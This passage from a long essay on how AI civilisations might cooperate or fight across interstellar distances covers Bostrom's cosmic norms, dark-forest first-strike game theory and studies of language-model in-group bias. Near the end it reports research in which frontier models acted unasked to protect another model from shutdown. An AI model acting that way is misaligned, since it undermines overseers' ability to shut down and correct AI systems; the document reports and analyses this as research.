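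Nodes can benefit from a border despite communication delays, because once they have agreed on one they can keep to it without communicating. They might not even have to negotiate. If two civilisations start at the same time and spread at the same speed, they meet on a flat surface halfway between their homes. If one starts earlier, the surface curves around the other. Sandberg's talk lists flat borders between civilisations with nearly equal technology, and an advantage for defenders, among the things that could stop wars in space. If neither side could gain by crossing the border, keeping to it would be a convention that required no trust.

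While the region is empty, however, one side can gain by entering it early. Hanson called such cheats "sooners", the name for settlers who entered Oklahoma before the legal date. Hanson (1998) noted in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a reply to the computer engineer Wei Dai, that the resources needed to catch sooners grow roughly exponentially with how far ahead they are. Dai thought that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area, who might prefer to become sooners themselves.

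### Concern for others' welfare

A relay-keeper that cares about its neighbour can gain from helping even if it gets nothing back. Suppose relay-keepers A and B each value a gain to the other at a fraction w of the same gain to themselves. If B cooperates, A gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it will cooperate if w is at least two-thirds. If B defects, A gets 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so it will cooperate if w is at least a quarter.

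When w is above two-thirds, cooperation needs no threats, and the delay before a reply doesn't affect it. When w is between a quarter and two-thirds, each node would run its relay if the other had stopped, but would rather leave the work to the other. A selfish node could exploit this by stopping first, and in a group of mildly generous nodes, each might wait for another to help.

Delay also limits which kinds of help are useful. If A and B are 100 light years apart and B suffers a famine, A sees it a century late, and A's advice takes another century to arrive. A general method for preventing famines could still be valuable.

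There is no strong reason to expect such concern in an AI by default. Bostrom's 2012 paper suggests that an alien from a social species might have evolved to feel loyalty or to resent free-riders, but that an AI might care only about the digits of pi. Sandberg and colleagues suggest a less direct motive. A civilisation unsure whether its values are right might leave room for other values, including those of aliens it meets, especially if it could not change its plans after its ships had left.

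### Bostrom's argument for cosmic norms

In his essay on the cosmic host, Bostrom argues that the most powerful minds in existence may already have norms, and that an AI built on Earth would have reason to follow them.

Bostrom's first premise is that such minds probably exist. The universe may be infinite or contain many regions like ours, we may live in a computer simulation, there may be gods, and people may yet build a superintelligence. These possibilities make it likely that a host exists somewhere, but most of them put it beyond the reach of any signal. Bostrom says it is far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains another civilisation. The premise therefore supports the existence of a host much more than that of an interstellar network.

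Bostrom argues that the host may care about places it does not control, out of benevolence or because events there affect its dealings with other members. The host might have some influence there if the inhabitants guess what it wants and expect it to respond to what they do.

The members must also share norms, through convergence or coordination. Their norms might converge because advanced societies with AI advisers tend towards the same values, or because AIs that depart from their makers' intentions all do so in the same way. Bostrom does not require complete harmony, since two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

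The last premise is that newcomers would have reason to comply. The prudential reason is that how the host treats them may depend on whether they comply. Bostrom gives several possible moral reasons. Cosmic norms might be part of what morality is. Newcomers might owe the host some deference, as guests follow house rules even if the rules seem odd. Or the host might know more about morality, since it knows more about nearly everything else.

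Bostrom concludes that people should make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen". It would cooperate widely and let the cosmic order determine how much its own wishes count, perhaps through one vote for each civilisation or one for each joule of free energy. He thinks the host might welcome such a newcomer as a trading partner.

The argument depends on a ladder of assumptions:

1. Advanced minds are rational in a way that lets them model and bargain with each other.
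2. Enough of them can coordinate on a very large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about distant places.
4. Some of these preferences give outsiders a reason to comply.
5. A newcomer can discover what the preferences are.

If each of the five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

Every step of this argument is open to doubt. Octopuses and slime moulds solve problems without anything like human bargaining, so intelligence need not lead to bargaining. Delay makes coordination harder, and a mind may not care about places it will never see. The host might dominate everyone else, in which case newcomers might have no moral reason to comply. If most advanced civilisations do not belong to the host, there is also less reason to treat its members' preferences as representative of everyone's. A superintelligence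 might work out which norms would suit many kinds of mind, but it could not tell by reasoning alone whether anyone had adopted them.

Bostrom calls the essay a draft and mostly says what may be true. A modest version of his advice, to build AIs that cooperate readily and do not always want more, could be sensible even if there is no host. The evidence that norms already exist is much weaker.

### Neighbours who would not take part

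Advanced minds might have no interest in one another. For example, an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would have no use for company. It might still be a dangerous neighbour, since it could always use more matter for its computers.

Others might be dormant. Sandberg and colleagues propose that old civilisations have taken control of large regions and are now waiting for the universe to cool. Erasing one bit of computer memory takes at least

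E = kT ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a physical constant. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will be some 10³⁰ times colder, and the same energy could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore save its energy. It would need to care about the distant future, or to pause itself so that the wait seemed short.

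Dormant nodes could respect a border, but they would be poor partners for anything that required a reply unless they left machines running to deal with visitors. The proposal also assumes a good deal of coordination, because impatient members must not use the energy early. Sandberg and colleagues suggest settling this before launch.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical reasoning behind waiting. A computer does not have to release the disorder from erased memory into the sky. It can transfer it to any matter that is not yet in equilibrium, such as a hot body next to a cold one, and the amount of disorder transferred per erased bit is the same at any date. Until a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used it up, it would have no reason to wait. Bennett and colleagues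 add that the cooling of the sky gives it a further reason to control as much of the universe as possible. If they are right, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as it can is more likely to compete for matter than to lie dormant. They warn, however, that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might undermine both arguments.

Minds might also choose not to expand. The futurist John Smart proposed in 2012 that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser computers until they resemble black holes, and that they avoid sending messages so that younger civilisations don't become too much like them. In 1984, the astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued that only societies that gave up material growth for other goals would survive the limits of their star systems, leaving the Galaxy to "highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

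Hanson quotes Papagiannis as an example of astronomers' intuitive theories about society, but his own model reaches the opposite conclusion. In it, civilisations that stay at home may be common, but those that spread determine what happens at the frontier. Hanson expects any colonists left behind the frontier to hurry to catch up with it and to have little interest in stopping to talk.

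## Fear, secrecy and deterrence

A node might also keep to itself because it is afraid. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the universe is like a forest at night, full of armed hunters who shoot anyone they find. If that were true, there would be no interstellar network, because every node would be either hiding or destroyed. Game theorists have taken the idea seriously because even peaceful nodes might attack each other out of caution.

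The argument has four premises:

1. Every node puts its own survival first.
2. No node can verify what another intends.
3. A weak node can become dangerous while signals are still on their way.
4. A first strike can destroy its target for good.

According to Mind Matters (2021), the novel calls the second and third premises "chains of suspicion" and "technological explosion". A peaceful node has to worry that its neighbour fears it, that its neighbour worries about being feared, and so on. It cannot safely wait until it is sure, because the neighbour may become too strong to stop. If a strike would end the danger permanently, the node seems to have good reason to strike as soon as it can.

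### Survival, suspicion and growth

Most AIs would probably want to survive, whatever their other goals, but that also gives them a reason not to provoke anyone. In *MAD with Aliens?*, Janne Korhonen argues that a civilisation gains no security by destroying a neighbour that could never harm it. Only a neighbour that might become dangerous is worth attacking, and it might also be able to hit back. He expects the most dangerous civilisations to be those that live in a single star system but can send weapons beyond it, because one attack could wipe them out. An AI with copies at ten stars would have less to fear from a single attack.

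Distance makes intentions hard to check, and strangers may not understand each other's messages. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) warn in *A Game of Stars* that this could lead to a "Hobbesian trap", in which two sides fight only because each distrusts the other. Suppose nodes A and B must each decide whether to strike before learning what the other has decided. The table gives example payoffs, with A's first.

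| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds fire | 3, 3 | −10, 2 |
| A strikes | 2, −10 | −5, −5 |

If B holds fire, A does best by holding fire too, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. But A loses so much if B strikes first that it should hold fire only if it is more than 83% sure that B will hold fire. If A thought B equally likely to strike or hold fire, it could expect −3.5 from holding fire and −1.5 from striking, so it should strike. Game theorists call the choice that does better at those even odds risk-dominant. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis find that war is risk-dominant in a similar game about the Cold War. They extend the argument to first contact, but say it might be premature to conclude that humans ought to strike first.

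Rapid growth adds to the pressure to strike. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reviews sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, including a 2024 simulation by Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy. In the simulation, a strong civilisation may attack a rising one if it expects to be overtaken and does not know what the other wants. Observations and attacks are instantaneous in this model, but between stars the target would keep growing while the attack was on its way.

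Korhonen points out that an attacker 200 light years away would see its target as it was 200 years ago, and its weapons would need at least another 200 years to arrive. By then the target would have had at least 400 years to develop, or 400,000 years of thinking time if it were an AI that ran 1,000 times faster than a human mind. Growth fast enough to make waiting dangerous also makes a distant attack less likely to succeed.

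### Whether a first strike can be decisive

American planners faced a similar choice early in the Cold War. In 1954, a study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The advocates of preventive war lost the debate, partly because the Soviet Union would almost certainly have had some weapons left to retaliate with.

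Korhonen thinks an interstellar attacker would have an even harder time. It would need to find every settlement that could retaliate, including habitats in the cold outer parts of a star system. The target might have sent out colony ships since the light the attacker sees left it. A target that looks weak might also be a decoy, which an advanced civilisation could set up to imitate a primitive one and destroy whoever attacks it.

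A few survivors could make the strike pointless. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people could become seven billion in about 700 years if their numbers grew by 1% a year. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, and 700 years would require 2% growth. Either is a short respite for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. An AI might recover much sooner if a single backup and a working factory survived.

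Other civilisations might also see the attack and decide that the attacker was too dangerous to leave alone. Korhonen combines these risks in a formula:

chance of punishment = 1 − (F × H × D × N)

An attacker avoids punishment only if it has found every vital target, its weapons hit them, the hits permanently destroy the ability to retaliate, and no third party steps in. If each of these has a 95% chance, the risk of punishment is 18.5%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is 34%. To get the risk below 1%, the attacker would need to be about 99.75% sure of each.

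The formula probably overstates the risk of punishment, because it assumes that any failure leads to it. Survivors might not know who attacked them, or might prefer to hide. The formula also leaves out the danger of waiting. An attacker that thought its neighbour had a 50% chance of eventually destroying it might accept an 18.5% risk of retaliation. Korhonen's analysis shows that the fourth premise is doubtful and that a strike would be a gamble even for a very confident attacker, but it doesn't rule out that some frightened nodes would take it. He also accepts that some might attack out of ideology or have nothing to fear from retaliation.

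### Unseen neighbours and hiding

Dam studies the danger from third parties in more detail. In the model, a node that has located another can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The node tries to survive for as many time steps as possible, but can never be sure that it has detected every other node nearby.

In one example, a node has located another that is a known aggressor. The aggressor attacks at every step after the first, and each attack has a 99% chance of succeeding. If the node strikes, it has a 90% chance of destroying the aggressor. It also has a 10% chance of dying from other causes at each step. Over three steps, with nobody else involved, the node is alive at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

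An unseen party could reverse this result by punishing the strike, or by protecting a node that held fire. Dam proves that striking is sure to remain the better choice, whatever else the node believes, only if the chance that an unseen party acts is no more than

m / (m + a(n − 1))

where m is the advantage of striking when nobody else acts, a is the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and n is the number of steps after the first. In this example m is 0.72, a is 0.9 and n is 2, so the limit is about 44.5%. Over 200 later steps it falls to about 4%. For a strike, the limit is always below 50% if unseen parties could be close enough to respond by the next step.

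Above the limit, some possible belief about the unseen parties always makes another choice better. A node with good evidence about its neighbourhood might not hold that belief, and might still be right to strike. Distance also helps the attacker. With six later steps, the limit rises from 40% to 77% if the nearest unseen party needs five steps to respond instead of one. Dam therefore does not recommend any one choice, but it shows that knowing everything about one neighbour is not enough to justify attacking it.

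Hiding avoids some of these risks. Dam reports that Chao Yu revised the dark forest rule in 2015 to recommend hiding over attacking, because a hunter who shoots may reveal itself to better hunters. But anything that stores knowledge takes up space and gives off some heat, so no node can be sure of staying hidden. Secretive nodes might still form small closed networks, because a node afraid to broadcast could send narrow beams to partners it trusted.

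Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding even one civilisation nearby should make us less afraid, because it would suggest that there are many more we have not seen and that something keeps them from attacking. They leave open what that is. It could be fear of witnesses, which would protect newcomers too, or the others could all be well hidden, which would not.

### How fear could lead to a treaty

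In the game with A and B, both nodes prefer peace to a successful strike, so an agreement that makes a strike less damaging or less useful could help both.

| Change to the game | How sure A must be that B will hold fire |
|---|---|
| None | more than 83% |
| Backups cut the loss from a surprise strike from 10 to 6 | more than 50% |
| Retaliation cuts the payoff for a surprise strike from 2 to 0 | more than 63% |
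| Both | more than 25% |

An AI system that fears attack would have reason to want its neighbour to feel safe. A treaty might allow each side to keep hidden backups and some means of retaliation, but restrict anything useful mainly for a surprise attack.

Fast ships would be an obvious subject for such a treaty. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the power of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. He advises mission planners to confirm that a probe's destination has no intelligent life, or that the probe could not seem dangerous to it. Two nodes could agree to announce launches and keep fast ships away from inhabited systems. Each could check this by watching the other's ships, without knowing what the other was thinking, though a hidden launch might go unnoticed.

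Disarming would be slower. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of Anders Sandberg's talk, deals between distant parties are harder when they cannot act at the same moment. The two sides could take turns, each giving up a few weapons after seeing the other do so. At a distance of 100 light years, ten such exchanges would take 2,000 years.

The delay condition for any promise that depends on punishment would also apply to the treaty. Outsiders might help even if they were slow to respond. Dam cites a 2010 model by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel in which two groups might fight because they fear a surprise attack. In the model, the promise that an outsider will eventually impose a settlement makes peace easier to sustain.

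None of this would stop a node that wanted conquest. If a surprise strike had a payoff of 5, as cheating does in the prisoner's dilemma, A would strike even if it was certain that B was peaceful.

### Defence between galaxies

Sandberg also argued that mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return, fails at large enough scales. A civilisation that filled a galaxy might have no centre whose loss would end it, and retaliation from another galaxy would take millions of years, so peace would have to depend more on strong defences than on threats.

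Rob Wiblin, drawing on an AI researcher's analysis, describes a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. The attacker could combine lasers from many stars into a beam that would blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The beam would arrive without warning, but the information used to aim it would be 5 million years old by then. It could hit planets and stars, which move predictably, but would probably miss habitats that changed course at random.

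Missiles could steer towards such habitats, but even if they travelled at 90% of the speed of light, defenders could see the launch up to 280,000 years before they arrived. The defenders would only need to push the missiles slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Wiblin concludes that prepared galactic civilisations would probably settle into a stable patchwork, because an attacker would use far more resources in a war than it could gain by conquest. Even an attacker with an ideological aim might achieve it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

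That conclusion does not extend to young civilisations or close neighbours. A species living on only one planet cannot dodge a laser, and a laser fired from 4.2 light years away would arrive only 8.4 years after the light used to aim it left the target.

Sandberg's list of things that could prevent war also includes "scorched earth" strategies, in which defenders destroy their own resources so that an invader gains nothing. This could deter an attacker that wants the resources, but not one acting out of fear, which would welcome their destruction. Borders between equals might not last either if there is still unclaimed space. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) finds that when two groups of one species race to settle the universe and can see each other's plans, the group with more resources takes everything. The weaker group would then have a reason to hide its plans.

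### Torres and Ćirković on humanity's descendants

The philosopher Phil Torres argued in Nautilus in 2018 that colonising space could make human extinction more likely. Torres assumed there are no advanced aliens, so the danger would come from our own descendants. New environments and self-modification would split humanity into many species, and isolation would give them different languages, religions and politics. They would find each other hard to understand, and some might doubt that the others could feel pain. Each would then arm itself for protection, which would make it look threatening to the rest.

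People on Earth escape this spiral partly by having a government that can punish violence. Torres thinks no government could do the same across interstellar space, since even a planet 20 light years away would have to wait at least 40 years for an answer to a call for help. Deterrence would fail too, because with billions of species, a victim might not know whom to punish, and new weapons might outpace defences. A species might then strike first only because it feared a later attack. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable".

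In a reply published the same year, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković (2018) accuses Torres of conflating several claims. These include the reasonable speculation that people might settle Mars and the unreasonable one that they might build weapons able to destroy a galaxy. To scatter the stars of the Milky Way, such a weapon would have to release as much energy as more than 3,000 suns converted entirely into energy, and the stars would take at least tens of millions of years to disperse.

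Torres also treats all colonies alike, however long the delay between them. Ćirković compares the delays between nearby stars to those within ancient empires, and thinks that only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres describes.

Bostrom argued that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, but this does not mean that every goal will be equally common. An AI that wanted to build spaceships would easily outcompete one that wanted to make paperclips, so it would be more likely to spread.

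Ćirković believes that aggression comes from natural selection and that our descendants will leave it behind once they stop evolving biologically. This is hard to reconcile with his example in which a spaceship-builder wins because its goal helps it compete. The same kind of selection could favour aggressive AIs that were never biological.

Ćirković's argument about resources is stronger. Attackers would have long supply lines, and even if civilisations defended 99% of the Galaxy's stars, more than a billion would be undefended. This makes plunder a poor motive for war, but it does not rule out attacks motivated by fear. Ćirković expects wars of ideology to be rare as well, because spreading ideas by radio or self-copying software takes fewer resources than invasion. Among AIs, such software could itself be a weapon, but only against a receiver that ran it.

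He also objects that Torres's reasoning would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where enemies can reach each other much more easily. And if aliens exist, staying at home would leave humanity an easy target. Torres is right that distance would make policing difficult, but this does not make war the default, because distance makes conquest difficult too. The likelihood of war may differ for descendants that stay alike and for a lineage that finds a way to police itself.

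### A simulation with language models

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used language models to simulate contact between civilisations. Its system, CosmoAgent, gave each civilisation a pacifist, militarist or isolationist outlook. In each round, a model chose how to divide a civilisation's growth between military power, technology and other resources, and could change its outlook or mobilise it for war. The civilisation could also offer friendship or cooperation to others it had discovered, reject their offers, or try to annihilate them. A second model checked that these decisions fitted the civilisation's outlook.

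The researchers compared games in which information arrived instantly with games in which it took longer to reach more distant civilisations. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023 and are far behind today's models. The table shows the share of decisions that changed with the delay, first for GPT-4 and then for GPT-3.5.

| Outlook | Actions towards others | Private actions, such as mobilising | Choice of outlook |
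|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | 21%, 9% | 56%, 13% | 11%, 11% |
| Militarist | 62%, 37% | 27%, 22% | 0%, 8% |
| Isolationist | 49%, 18% | 30%, 17% | 36%, 30% |

GPT-4's decisions changed more often than GPT-3.5's in nearly every category, but the figures do not show whether the changes made the civilisations more or less peaceful. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, and Xue and colleagues do not report how often decisions would have changed between two games with the same delay.

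When there was no delay, militarist civilisations declared war as soon as they met anyone. With delay, they still attacked weaker civilisations directly but built up their forces before confronting equals or superiors. This gave the others time to arm or find allies, though those that did neither fell further behind. Isolationists sometimes watched their neighbours for a while, then offered to cooperate with those that seemed harmless.

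Xue and colleagues say their results support Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing ourselves to aliens. But they programmed militarist civilisations to attack weaker ones, which they call a "hard-coded doctrine". Their instructions for militarists also described a dark forest universe and said "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated". The attacks are therefore not evidence that AIs would choose to attack. The names may also have influenced the models, since the militarists included the Klingons from *Star Trek* and the Three Body civilisation, named after Liu's novels. A fairer test would use neutral names and leave the models to assess whether other civilisations are dangerous.

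## Whether AIs form a common kind

AIs on different worlds might fear each other less if they saw themselves as the same kind of thing. A machine would then have an ally in any other machine it met, whoever had built it. Alex Tolley makes a similar assumption in an essay about how a machine civilisation would search the Galaxy. Machines travel through space more easily than living bodies do, so Tolley expects them to reach other stars first, and perhaps to replace the species that built them. They would then look for "others like themselves".

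The essay, which Tolley calls a light-hearted speculation, is mostly about how the machines would search. From a distance, they could not easily tell a civilisation of machines from a living species that uses machines. Signs of technology on a lifeless planet would be the best clue, but the equipment there might be a relic, or an outpost run by a living species elsewhere. In many cases, the machines would have to send a probe to find out. In one of Tolley's scenarios, machines and a biological species share a star system, and the visiting machines want to talk only to the machines there.

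Tolley assumes this preference without arguing for it. But visitors who wanted the history of a living planet should talk to whoever kept the records. To justify the preference, someone would have to show that machines form a common kind, meaning that they share a likeness that gives them a reason to cooperate. There are at least four candidates for such a likeness.

| Likeness | Reason to cooperate | Who it covers |
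|---|---|---|
| Substrate, the material a mind runs on | None by itself, though similar machines face similar hazards | Every mind that runs on, say, silicon chips |
| Descent from the same ancestor | None, unless selection or training has produced favour towards relatives | One lineage |
| Goals | Each gains when the other succeeds, if they want the same outcome | Any mind with that goal, including a biological one |
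| Decision procedure, the way a mind turns information into choices | Each can predict the other, and may take its own choice as evidence of the other's | Any mind that reasons in the same way |

### Four pairs of minds

Suppose two silicon AIs find a moon covered in ice. One wants to preserve it and the other wants to use the ice to cool its computers. Being made of the same material gives neither a reason to give way. It could even make conflict more likely, since both need the same metals and the same cold places to shed heat. Living things on Earth are also made of similar materials, which lets them eat each other. A wolf can live on sheep, for example, because both are made of much the same proteins and fats.

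Suppose an AI and a biological species both want the life on a planet to survive. They have no common ancestor and may think at very different speeds, which would make cooperation harder. But each is better off whenever the other protects the planet, so neither gains by cheating. The AI has more reason to side with this species than with another AI that wants to mine the planet.

Two copies of one AI that each want to survive are harder to classify. They have the same substrate, ancestor and decision procedure, and would describe their goals in the same words. But suppose they were on a damaged station with enough power to run only one of them. If each copy counts only the computer it runs on as itself, they are rivals. If each counts any running copy of its program as itself, they want the same thing, and could draw lots for the power without either losing anything it cared about. Their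 builders could choose between these two designs before launch. Even rival copies might have a reason to cooperate if they expected to make the same choice.

The last pair consists of two unrelated AIs trained by similar methods. Two civilisations might each let a machine try many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score. Both machines could end up planning ahead and checking their work in similar ways, which would make them easier for each other to predict. The training method has a large effect on how well an AI pursues a goal, but it doesn't determine the goal, since one civilisation may have rewarded healing and the other conquest.

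### Why evolution favoured relatives

The idea that like should help like is familiar from families. Biologists explain much of this behaviour by kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if the helper loses by it, because the relatives may carry the same gene. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton gave the condition as

r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses and b is what the relative gains, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, measures how much likelier the relative is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can raise three more, r × b is 1.5, and the gene spreads. If it does the same for a cousin, r × b is only 0.375, and the gene becomes rarer.

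The science writer Keith Cooper applies this to aliens in a dialogue published by Centauri Dreams. He describes kin selection as altruism "predicated by genes, not ethics". Aliens would not be our kin unless life had once spread between the planets, so we should not expect this kind of altruism from them. We should not expect it between AIs of independent origin either, since their relatedness, r, is zero.

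Even AIs with a common ancestor would not automatically favour each other. Kin selection works only if parents pass on a tendency to help, the tendency varies, and helping leads to more copies of that tendency. Language models do not normally develop this way. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its score at predicting text or completing tasks. If helping a copy of the model never affects the score, training does not directly reward that help.

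Selection might later produce a tendency to favour relatives in a lineage of probes that built replicas with small variations. A probe that repaired its relatives might leave more descendants than one that didn't. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1, as identical twins do, so selection would favour helping a copy whenever the recipient gained more descendants than the helper lost. The gain would be small, however, if the repaired probe went on to settle a star that another copy would have settled anyway.

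Builders could also train AIs to cooperate directly, by giving a team of copies a joint score. Which other AIs the copies would help would then depend on how they recognised a teammate. If they used a secret code, they would ignore strangers, but if they accepted any sign of a machine, they might also help an alien AI, including one that meant them harm.

A lineage that favoured its own members might treat outsiders worse. Cooper warns that a civilisation could be at peace with its own species and hostile to life on other planets. So even if the descendants of Earth's AIs were loyal to each other, we could infer little about how they would treat an AI from elsewhere.

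### What unrelated AIs might have in common

Unrelated AIs from distant civilisations could still have similar designs, because every builder works with the same physics. Computers produce heat, radiation damages small parts, and signals take time to cross a large machine. Builders also have goals in common, since anyone who wants a useful AI will want it to plan, learn and correct its mistakes.

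On Earth, models from different companies have turned out alike in some ways. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models from different laboratories were remarkably similar in their creative work, their errors, the attacks that worked on them and their choices in games.

AIs with the same weaknesses would have a reason to warn each other. If one found a hostile program that could take over its computers, it could send a description to others of similar design. But it could also use the program against them, and the more alike they were, the better the attack would work.

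Similar minds might also understand each other more easily. They could perhaps run each other's programs, or predict what a neighbour would probably do from what they would do themselves. That could keep two peaceful nodes from fighting out of suspicion, but it would make little difference if both wanted the same star.

Bostrom suggests that AIs whose goals differ from what their makers intended might nearly all go wrong "in the same direction", whichever civilisation built them. He says only that this may be true "for aught we know", because nobody understands the mechanisms well. If it is true, whether the AIs would be allies depends on the direction. AIs that all wanted the universe to contain as many proved theorems as possible could divide the work, but AIs that each wanted the highest possible score for themselves would be rivals.

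The similarity between today's models is weak evidence that AIs on different planets would form a common kind. Kundu and colleagues point out that companies train their models on overlapping data, which could explain much of the similarity. Two civilisations that had never met would have no texts in common, so their AIs would not learn the same habits that way, though both might be good at planning.

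### Preferences for AI-written text

If AIs felt any loyalty to their kind, we might expect present language models to favour the work of other models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had one description written by a person and another by a language model. The researchers asked models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open ones, to recommend one of the two without telling them who had written each description. They showed each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first. They also asked people to choose. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

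| Item | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The gap between people and models was large for products and smaller for the rest. It nearly disappeared for films with summaries written by the older GPT-3.5, where the figures were 57% for people and 56% for models. Only 13 people took part, so the human figures are rough.

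The models could have shown this bias without recognising an AI author. In *Reply to Yu et al.*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the models may have been reacting to "stylistic regularities" in AI prose and treating a familiar style as a sign of a good product. They agree that researchers still have to separate the possible causes. If style is the cause, the bias would favour a person who used a model to polish an advertisement, but not an alien AI with its own way of writing.

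Some models also favour text that they wrote themselves. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) study this self-preference in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. This is a different bias, and it would divide AIs because each model would prefer its own work to other models' work.

Models' preference reversed when researchers told them who the author was. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 versions from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 wrote its own version in each of the 30 styles, and then 556 people and 13 language models chose which text in each pair fitted the style better. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

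| Labels on the two texts | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 percentage points and models' by 34.3, both towards whichever text they thought was human. The bias persisted with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". When 14 models judged stories written by all 14, the bias was 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin think the models learned a human prejudice against machine art during training, partly from the human preferences that companies use to shape their models' answers.

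Both results could be true, since models might like the style of AI prose in an advertisement but rate a story lower when it is labeled as AI-written. A sense of common kind should have shown most clearly when the models knew the author was an AI, but in that case they preferred the human author.

### How models treat other AIs and people

Psychologists have long known that people favour their own group even when the groups are meaningless. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran the classic test of this with 64 AI agents in two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by picking one of 13 options, where giving more to one meant giving less to the other. When both groups were made up of AIs, the agents favoured their own. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism vanished, though it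 could return if the agents doubted this.

The agents discriminated against other AIs because of a meaningless label, but treated humans fairly as long as they believed they were dealing with humans. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned favouritism from human writing, along with a separate norm of treating humans well, which they follow only when they recognise a human.

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) supports the first half of this explanation. The study had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have only learned to predict text, produced sentences that praised the speaker's own group and disparaged others. Only some of the models with further training did so.

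Models pick up loyalties to humanity in the same way. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals*, found that models prefer saving one human over several animals more strongly than people do. The preference disappeared when the humans and animals had equal mental abilities. A computer program is no more closely related to a human than to a pig, so the preference cannot come from shared substrate or descent.

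The best-known sign of loyalty between AIs comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026). All eight models tested sometimes acted, unasked, to protect another model from being shut down, and they did so more for a model that had cooperated with them before. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers considered several possible explanations: imitation of human behaviour, an aversion to harming any agent, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

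A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested the last of these by replacing the threatened AI with a human employee who might be fired. Everything else stayed the same, including the record of past cooperation. Across four models, the rates of protection for the AI and the human did not differ significantly, so the models' tendency to protect a colleague does not seem to depend on the colleague being an AI.

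Losing a job is not the same as being shut down, so equal protection against the two does not necessarily show equal concern. Another language model scored many of the results, and the replication did not test what caused the behaviour.

### Playing against a copy

Games can test whether an AI is loyal to its own model in particular. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player received 10 points a round and could put any number of them into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the players then split it equally. For each point a player contributed, it lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8.

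The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. In some games they told each model it was playing "another AI agent", and in others they falsely told it that it was playing itself. They also varied the instructions and ran 100 games for each combination. The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed when it was told it was playing itself.

| Instructions to both players | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
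|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the common good first | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Maximise your own points | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Maximise your own points, reworded | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The models with public-spirited instructions became less generous towards themselves, although loyalty to copies should have raised contributions under both sets of instructions. Long and Teplica suspect that the opponent's abilities affected the models' choices, since some responses mentioned that both players could reason equally well. A player may contribute less if it expects a clever opponent to cheat.

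The last row comes from a second version of the experiment, in which the researchers rephrased the instructions and stopped asking for reasons or repeating the opponent's name every round. Most of the effect disappeared. The repetition may have contributed to it, since in one of the original games Sonnet 4 wrote of a "SEVENTH reminder" and treated it as a hint to compete.

Long and Teplica also had four real copies of one model play together. When instructed to put the group first, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it was told that the others were copies. GPT-4o showed no statistically reliable change. This is some evidence that a model can contribute more when playing with its copies, but the effect depends on the model and the instructions.

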